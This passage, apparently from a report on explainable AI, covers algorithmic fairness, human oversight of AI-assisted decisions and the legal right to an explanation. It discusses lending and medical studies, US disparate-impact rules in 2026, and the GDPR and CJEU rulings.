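A SHAP explanation of one patient's score would probably have shown the hospital a list of diagnoses, medicines and earlier bills. These all look like sensible evidence of illness, so an accurate list would have given no reason for alarm. Comparing average scores by race would not have helped either, because black patients were on average at the 52nd percentile and white patients at the 50th. The researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with a measure of health that the algorithm had not been trained to predict.

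They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. Among the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores, 14.1 per cent were black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The total-cost model's top group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending and 10.5 per cent of active chronic conditions, compared with 12.1 and 14.8 per cent for the chronic-conditions model's top group. So the choice of target changed the racial make-up of the top group much more than it changed predictive performance.

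The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the model to predict a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The repair depended on knowing what the developers had trained the model to predict, and did not require explanations of individual scores. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outside researchers rarely find out what a model was trained to predict.

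### Tracing a disparity to its source

Explanations are more useful once someone has found a disparity. Because Shapley values add up to the difference between a person's score and a common average, their group averages add up to the difference between the groups:

$$\bar f_A-\bar f_B=\sum_i\bigl(\bar\phi_{i,A}-\bar\phi_{i,B}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar f_A$ is group A's average score and $\bar\phi_{i,A}$ is the average contribution of input $i$ in that group. In the town divided by the river, the postcode contributes 0.30 on average for group A and -0.30 for group B. The difference is 0.60, the whole gap between approval rates of 80 and 20 per cent. With 30 inputs instead of one, an analyst could use a table of these differences to decide which inputs to examine first.

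Explanations can help show discrimination, but this takes data on many applicants and their groups, which a woman refused a loan does not have. The analyst must also decide whether an input that accounts for a gap between groups has a legitimate purpose. If income accounts for most of a gap in lending, the bank can defend using it more easily than it could defend using a postcode.

Ferrara describes a related method that can find differences hidden by equal approval rates. A model might favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. The Equal Treatment Inspector is a second model that predicts each person's group from the Shapley values alone. If it does better than chance, the explanations differ between groups. It would be right 80 per cent of the time in the divided town. The test is very strict, though, because a legitimate input that is distributed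 differently between the groups would also produce a positive result.

Disparities are also hard to measure in small groups. An auditor who divides applicants by race, sex and age at once may have only a few dozen people in each category, where a large gap can arise by chance. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and report the smallest disparity the data could reveal, instead of a fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule. With a fixed threshold, an auditor may mistake chance gaps in small groups for real disparities and overlook real ones in large groups.

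### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Tracing a disparity this way assumes that the explanations are equally good for everyone. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and argue that researchers have too often taken this for granted. Balagopalan and colleagues tested the assumption in *The Road to Explainability Is Paved with Bias* (2022), using data on finance, health care, college admissions and criminal justice. They measured how closely simple explanatory models matched the black-box models they were meant to describe, and found significant differences between groups.

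An overall figure can hide such differences. Suppose nine-tenths of applicants belong to a majority group, and a simple model matches the bank's network for 95 per cent of them but for only 75 per cent of the minority. The bank can truthfully report 93 per cent agreement, but a minority applicant is five times as likely as a majority applicant to get an explanation based on a prediction that differs from the network's.

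Popoola and Sheppard identify three ways explanations become unequal. The training data may represent a group poorly. The explanation method may fit the model less well for that group, as in the bank's case. Or the advice may be harder for the group's members to follow, for instance because they have lower incomes and would need a larger increase to qualify.

They propose that people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive explanations drawn from the same distribution, whatever their protected attributes:

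$$P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a)=P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b)$$

Explanations can reveal discrimination that outcome measures would miss. In a hypothetical example, two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute both get loans, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them and income more generously in favour of the other.

The condition works only if the relevant facts are well chosen. If postcode counts as relevant, the lender by the river meets the condition perfectly, because everyone at the same address gets the same explanation, but the approval rates are still 80 and 20 per cent. Popoola and Sheppard accept that fair explanations do not make a model fair. They also argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because doing so requires assumptions about causes that observational data cannot supply.

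### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A bank that traces a disparity to one input may be tempted to delete that input. The most relevant test of this approach is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by FinRegLab, an American research organisation, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. They applied commercial and open-source explanation tools to models that predicted default from credit records. Some of the tools reliably identified inputs that mattered to the predictions, even in complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything.

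Finding the inputs behind a disparity was less helpful for reducing it. Dropping those inputs tended to reduce accuracy without narrowing the disparity much, as one would expect if the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. Automated searches that adjusted the whole model did better, and gave lenders a range of models that balanced accuracy and disparity differently.

Such a search can add the disparity to the quantity that training minimises:

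$$\min_f\ \text{error}(f)+\lambda\,\bigl|P(\text{approve}\mid A=a)-P(\text{approve}\mid A=b)\bigr|$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the program optimizes only for accuracy. As $\lambda$ rises, it gives more weight to narrowing the gap in approval rates, even if the model makes more errors. The bank trains a model with each of several values of $\lambda$ and compares the models on applicants whose data it held back. If one model is right 84 per cent of the time with a gap of 18 percentage points, and another is right equally often with a gap of 11, the second is a less discriminatory alternative.

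Many different models can be about equally accurate (predictive multiplicity), so a less discriminatory alternative to the one in use is likely to exist. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that the law should therefore expect companies to look for such alternatives. This is reasonable, since a company can search for them while it develops its model, and a refused applicant cannot. An explanation of the model in use will not show the applicant that the company could have chosen another with a smaller gap between groups.

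The search has limits. A reduction in the gap among past applicants may partly disappear among new ones, and the program reduces only the kind of disparity that someone has chosen to measure. It also needs data on protected attributes during development, even if the finished model does not use them. Critics regard this use of the data as a form of discrimination in itself. Supporters reply that the finished model applies the same rule to every applicant, and that a bank that refuses to examine its model's effects will keep whatever disparity the model has.

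### American law in late 2026

The search for alternatives grew out of disparate-impact law, which dates to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about employment. In a typical claim, the plaintiff first shows that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The defendant may respond that the policy serves a legitimate need, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would also meet that need. The lender by the river could defend its rule by proving that postcodes predict repayment, but would lose if the plaintiff showed that another model predicted repayment equally well with a smaller gap.

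The Supreme Court has also allowed such claims for age discrimination in employment and, in 2015, for housing. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending in general, allows them. Regulators had assumed since 1977 that it did.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the rules under that act, reversed this position on 22 April 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the act does not provide for an "effects test". In the bureau's view, an unintended disparity is no longer a violation, but lenders may not use neutral criteria as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming people because of a protected characteristic. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and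 Discouragement Standards* (2026).

The CFPB argues from the wording of the act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but lacks phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable", which the Supreme Court relied on in the housing case. The bureau also worries that liability for effects leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when writing their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

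This change matters more to the refused applicant by the river than any improvement in explanation methods. If courts accept the bureau's reading, she would now have to show that the lender chose postcodes in order to exclude group B. SHAP and counterfactuals cannot show why someone chose an input, so she would need evidence such as emails or testimony.

The courts may not accept the CFPB's rule change. The bureau acknowledges that two federal appeals courts have found that the credit act allows disparate-impact claims, although it considers their reasoning thin. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second suit against the rule.

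Other federal agencies have also retreated from disparate-impact liability, following an April 2025 executive order against it. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed deleting its rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the question to the courts. In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

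People can still bring disparate-impact claims over jobs and housing, including mortgages, because the Supreme Court has interpreted federal statutes to allow them and no agency can repeal a statute. Some states also have their own rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's, which covers lenders, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Several industry commenters told the CFPB that lenders would have to keep checking their models for disparities because of these other laws.

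## How explanations change the decisions of human overseers

Suppose the bank has a loan officer review each of its network's recommendations before refusing anyone. For this applicant, the officer's screen lists -0.25 for income and -0.15 for postcode. Companies and lawmakers often rely on such reviewers, assuming that someone who sees an explanation of the model's output will notice when it is wrong or unfair and overrule it.

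Overseers can make mistakes by following bad advice (overreliance) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). A useful explanation would reduce both kinds of mistake. The simplest test is to give some people recommendations with explanations, give others the same recommendations without them, and compare their decisions.

### Noticing discrimination

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would resist a system that openly discriminated. The researchers, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers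 then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic model. Each characteristic came with a grade based on LIME, so someone using a generic model might see two pluses beside "male" and a minus beside "female". The researchers also warned the generic-model group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

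The professionals followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. Those who decided without a model favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with a fair model and became a preference for men with a generic one. The generic models, which favoured Germans, also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

No group received the generic advice without the grades, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations made people more or less willing to discriminate. People might have followed the generic models even more closely without explanations. But displaying the weights and adding a warning did not make professionals warier of a discriminatory model than of a fair one.

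Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion. The models' recommendations still affected the outcome, since a small influence on many decisions is enough to disadvantage a group. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

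Those professionals could at least see that gender counted. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) studied explanations that left it out. Participants played hiring managers and chose between 60 pairs of candidates, each with a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. For the middle 20 pairs, a supposed AI assistant recommended a candidate. When a man competed with a woman, it always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to the others. Half the groups also saw counterfactual explanations, for instance that the other candidate would have been recommended with a higher education score. These explanations were false, because gender alone decided the recommendation in mixed-gender pairs.

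Participants followed the assistant about 70 per cent of the time when the candidates were comparable, and the explanations did not significantly change this. When Kuhl and Bush asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool, only 8 of 294 mentioned a systematic bias. The question was optional, so a few more may have noticed one without reporting it. But 51 people offered theories about how the assistant worked, including that it preferred the candidate on the left.

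In the last 20 pairs, which participants judged without help, those who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured. Oddly, those who had also seen explanations shifted towards the other gender, which is not a correction either. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked some resistance, perhaps without people realising it. The comparison includes only the 130 participants, in four groups, who judged equally qualified pairs both before and after using the assistant. The difference is statistically significant, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

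The explanations people see seem to affect which of a model's predictions they override. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to judge someone's occupation from a short biography, with help from a model that highlighted the words behind its prediction. People overrode more of the predictions that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were obviously about gender and irrelevant to the job, but tended to go along with stereotyped mistakes when the words looked relevant to the job. Neither kind of explanation helped them distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

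This is discouraging for lending, where discrimination is more likely to work through a proxy. The explanations given to officers at the lender by the river would show only a postcode, which an officer might consider a sensible reason.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Experiments on accuracy suggest that explanations often make people agree with an AI system more, whether or not it is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw its written reasons, in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

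Adding reasons to the predictions did not significantly change how often people were right. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none, while extremely persuasive reasons were less effective, perhaps because they sounded exaggerated. An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra agreement didn't improve accuracy because agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. People who saw only predictions were already fairly good at sensing which ones to reject. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations based on rules or inputs often failed to improve decisions more than predictions alone did.

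A field experiment found a similar pattern in real work. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied 228 people who made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries to a global health competition, screening out weak entries before the organiser, MIT Solve, reviewed the rest more closely. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some also saw a written rationale for it. According to an early version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, the rationales made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the advice on subjective criteria, where an entry's merit is a matter of opinion, but made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts were as susceptible to the rationales as non-experts.

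The 2025 version reported that recommendations improved on unaided screening, with or without rationales. The latest account, an abstract that the research group TECHNIS published for a talk in November 2026, compares the decisions with an independent expert benchmark. It reports that recommendations alone improved the decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, even though screeners followed them more. The rationales were especially good at persuading people to reject entries, so screeners rejected more good ideas. If loan officers react the same way, a fluent explanation citing an applicant's debts could make them more likely to uphold a wrongful refusal.

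### When the average improves

Explanations can raise average accuracy and still make people worse at catching errors. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73 per cent of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. If $a$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, $g$ the gain in those cases and $l$ the loss in the others, the average effect is

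$$\Delta=a\,g-(1-a)\,l$$

Here $\Delta$ is $0.73\times6.3-0.27\times4.9$, a gain of about 3.3 points. The break-even point, where $\Delta$ is zero, is $a=l/(g+l)$, or 44 per cent. If the students reacted the same way to a worse system, explanations would still help on average as long as the system was right more than 44 per cent of the time.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report similar figures for people without medical training. Nature Medicine published a later version of the study in August 2026. The researchers asked 623 participants to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system that was right about 10 of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each kind of help.

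| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | -14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | -15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | -17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | -21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The average benefit was 2.9 points because the AI was usually right, but it would disappear if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 per cent. The additional loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the kinds of help were not.

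The explanations misled people because they were plausible. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a warning sign for melanoma. Lay people also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

Someone who only wants more correct answers might accept this trade-off, but it makes little sense for oversight, because the overseer is there to catch the model's mistakes. Lay people were right 69.7 per cent of the time alone and 75.8 per cent with help, but the AI was right 83.3 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying it every time. If explanations improve a reviewer's accuracy mainly by making the reviewer copy the model, the bank could get the same improvement by removing the reviewer.

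### Whether expertise protects people

Doctors were better at resisting the AI's errors. Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph from a long list. AI help raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice barely affected the doctors. They improved most when they saw only the prediction and least when they saw written explanations, although this difference was not statistically significant.

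In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu gives a likely reason why expertise matters. A doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

The difficulty of the task may partly explain the doctors' resilience to wrong advice. Alone, they got the first diagnosis right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so they had few correct answers for wrong advice to change. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. This comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that knowledge protects people, at least from mistakes in their own field.

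Khanna and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, explanations most hurt competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. Overconfident novices gained 9.9 points overall. People who know they might be wrong are open to persuasion, and the explanations were equally persuasive whether the advice was good or bad. On average, students treated the AI with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

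When people see the AI's advice may matter as well. Half the participants in the skin study made their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the others saw the advice first. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among doctors who saw written explanations, it raised the share by 19 points. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Letting people decide first seems like a reasonable precaution with some support, though Xu and colleagues call the evidence for it clear.

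### When an explanation makes checking cheap

The most useful account of why explanations so often fail is that checking them is too much work. Vasconcelos and colleagues made this case in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with five experiments on 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. They treat overreliance as a choice about effort. In a simplified version, a person checks the advice if

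$$(1-a)\,b>c$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $b$ is the value of catching a mistake and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, catching a mistake is worth one euro, and checking takes effort worth 30 cents. Checking is worth only 20 cents on average, so it is rational to go along with the advice. If an explanation cuts the effort to 5 cents, checking becomes worthwhile.

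Vasconcelos and colleagues found that overreliance on AI depended on how difficult the task was, how difficult the explanation was and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. For example, finding the exit of a large maze is hard, but if the AI draws its route, a person can follow the line and see whether it runs into a wall. Many of the disappointing results elsewhere arose because the explanation was as hard to evaluate as the original question.

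*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) summarises a review by Fok and Weld, which concluded that explanations mostly fail to make a person and an AI system together perform better than either alone, unless the explanations help the person verify the answer.

A loan officer cannot check a prediction of default at the time of review, as one could check a path through a maze. Learning that the applicant's income lowered her score by 0.25 does not make the prediction easier to check, but it can help the officer identify which entry to compare with her payslip. Explanations could therefore help human reviewers catch wrong data even if they do not help them catch wrong predictions.

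An explanation can also help overseers catch a wrong answer if the explanation is visibly faulty. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI system whose findings and explanations both contained errors. Written explanations generally led to overreliance, but they improved performance when their quality matched the correctness of the finding, so that a wrong finding came with a visibly faulty explanation. Good explanations for wrong findings misled participants into agreeing with them. Faithfulness therefore has practical value for overseers, because an explanation that accurately describes a model's bad reasoning is more likely to look suspicious than one written to sound convincing.

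Designers can also make people less likely to agree automatically with a model's advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites work on fact-checking in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw evidence both for and against a claim. It describes other designs that reduce overreliance by making people think before they see the advice and its explanation, though people like using these designs less. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21 per cent compared with explanations that scored the importance of each input.

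The instructions overseers receive also affect their decisions. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when a researcher encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Lane and colleagues' early version contains a hint of the same thing. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale to examine. Some people treat explanations as claims to check, and they may benefit from them more than the average results suggest.

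### Choosing not to look

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) provides the best evidence that explanations can make overseers resist discrimination. In its lending experiment, participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of 10,000 dollars. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made the most profit.

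This fits the occupation experiment, in which people also reacted to explanations that openly pointed to a sensitive attribute. It is harder to reconcile with the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which professionals in Italy and Germany followed an openly discriminatory model as readily as a fair one. But Chan's experiment measured what changes when people learn of a penalty, whereas the Joint Research Centre's had no group that was unaware of it.

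Pay may also explain some of the difference, since the professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed. Chan varied participants' pay directly. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes how 2,512 people recruited online reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could choose whether to see an explanation before deciding. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*.

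*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the risk scores but only about 45 per cent chose the explanations. People whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the scores and more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people with a fixed bonus. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic facts with arbitrary details, so they were not simply saving time. They seem to have avoided information that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable.

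A difference of 50 cents was enough to produce this. A bank employee with a target for bad debts has much more at stake, and most software makes it easy to leave an explanation unopened. Even if the bank made the explanation appear automatically, the employee could still decide without thinking about it.

In Chan's other experiment, people undervalued explanations even though fairness and profit did not conflict. The AI had labelled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

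This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, participants now knew that the AI had probably misjudged it. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when Chan walked them through the logic, and then by 23.7 per cent. A loan officer may have information about an applicant that the model lacks. Perhaps the most promising use of an explanation is to show the officer whether that information bears on the model's result, but people apparently need help to see that it does.

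### Human oversight as a safeguard

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that they assumed, without good evidence, that people can do so. Some of the policies ask for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the algorithm and do not rely on it too much. Green argues that people generally cannot meet that standard, and that explanations do not reliably help them.

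Green's second objection is that a policy promising human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the decision, although that official had little chance of spotting the problem. The 2022 ACM principles contain a similar warning that transparency should not legitimise a system or shift responsibility.

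Some human overseers do improve decisions. Doctors in the skin study largely resisted wrong advice, and Chan's participants overruled a profitable recommendation because it was discriminatory. An official may also catch an absurd mistake that no experiment tested for. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but a reviewer's presence doesn't prove that a system is safe, particularly when the reviewer is busy and has an incentive to agree.

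Removing the algorithm would not solve the problem either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals who decided alone had their own preferences about gender and nationality, and people's preferences still influenced their choices when they had a fair model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the centre's conclusions, therefore recommends monitoring the final outcomes of decisions that people and AI make together. It also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, so that the organisation does not depend on individual judgement in each case.

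Overseers will find the job harder as software takes on longer tasks, because they may have to follow a sequence of actions instead of reviewing one recommendation at a time, as a loan officer does. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that AI agents, which carry out work with some autonomy, need more than a human in the loop. They examine auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it.

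The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly judges in its 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decision-making that many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems are too optimistic. It also suggests practical measures for the organisations that build and use these systems.

Green would go further and put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. A bank could produce that kind of evidence fairly cheaply by slipping recommendations it knows to be wrong into its officers' ordinary work, with explanations for some and not others, and counting how many the officers catch.

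## The right to an explanation, in ethics and in law

A bank might conclude from these experiments that explanations help its loan officers too little to justify the expense. The woman it refused a loan could still say that the bank owes her an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Laws in Europe and the United States give her a legal claim to reasons, but they differ widely in how much the bank must tell her.

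### What an explanation is owed for

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases the right on informed self-advocacy, her term for a person's ability to represent their own interests to the people who make decisions about them. The forward-looking part of this ability requires a loan applicant to know the bank's rules well enough to plan around them, for instance by paying off a debt before applying. The backward-looking part requires an applicant who is refused to know enough to notice a mistake or unfair treatment and hold someone responsible. People can't easily avoid banks, employers and schools, so they have a strong interest in being able to deal with them on informed terms. Vredenburgh argues that this interest supports a right as long as institutions can satisfy it without an unreasonable burden.

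Vredenburgh thinks people need to know both which rules produced a decision and what justifies those rules. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations provide information only about the rules, not about why the woman's postcode should count.

Self-advocacy is less help to someone whose refusal was correct and who can do nothing to change it. In *Is Explainable AI Intrinsically Valuable?*, Nathan Colaner (2022) argues that explanations have value apart from their results, because systems nobody can explain may be dehumanising. On this view, giving the woman reasons treats her as someone who can understand and judge them. The argument has some force, but it requires the reasons to be true. Sending her a fluent letter about her debts that leaves out the influence of her religion would not show her respect.

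In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that the right can deliver what its supporters want. She argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and she recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes. The evidence on faithfulness supports her argument for complicated models, but it is weaker support for abandoning the right altogether, since many useful explanations are simple. If the bank recorded the woman's income as 2,000 euros a month when she earns 3,000, showing her the entry would be enough.

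### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London objects that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. They use these drugs because studies show that patients do better on them. By contrast, plausible theories about disease have led doctors to give treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that a diagnostic system should have to be proven accurate for a specific use, and that insisting on an explainable system could lead to more deaths if it is less accurate.

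This argument is strong in medicine, and it fits the skin-cancer experiments, in which persuasive explanations led lay people into mistakes. It is weaker for the woman and her bank, because their interests are partly opposed and she can't opt out of the bank's refusal, whereas a patient wants the same thing as the doctor and can decline the aspirin.

Lending also has no equivalent of the clinical trial. The bank can show that its network predicts default well on average, but that does not show that the decision about her was fair. Even in medicine, accuracy is reassuring only if the system predicts the right thing, and the American hospital algorithm did not.

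### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019) point out that human decisions are opaque too. When a judge explains a sentence, she cites evidence, aims and legal rules. Nobody asks her which neurons fired or can check whether the reasons she gives are the ones that moved her. Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is unfair to demand an account of a machine's inner workings when we accept ordinary reasons from people, and that explanations of machine decisions should generally give the same kind of reasons.

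Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*. They identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and they apply their argument to automated transport. If an automated car brakes hard for a shadow, engineers need to know what in its design produced the error, because every other car of that model has the same design. Hearing that the car "thought" it saw an obstacle does not help them much.

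People also have a lifetime's experience of how other people make mistakes, and much less experience with machines. The newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on the word "Posting", which no human reader would have done.

The reply succeeds for engineers and auditors, but it is a weaker argument for giving a refused customer a longer explanation, because she wants the ordinary kind of reason that Zerilli and colleagues already accept.

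### What the GDPR says

European data protection law does apply a double standard. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

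Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The regulation mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The preamble helps courts interpret the law but is not legally binding.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi took this omission seriously in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). The European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version left it in the preamble. Articles 13 and 14 also use the same phrase about "logic" for information companies must provide when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the phrase covers only a general description of how a system works. They called this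 a right to be informed.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. At a minimum, it should enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also questioned the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can work out the result. This is true of a points system but less so of a neural network, whose output a customer could not work out in her head even if the bank gave her every number in it.

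For some years it was also unclear who had to provide the explanation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. On that view, an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency had made no decision and the bank did not know the logic behind the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the ruling as holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person.

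### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on explanations, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract that cost 10 euros a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the rating.

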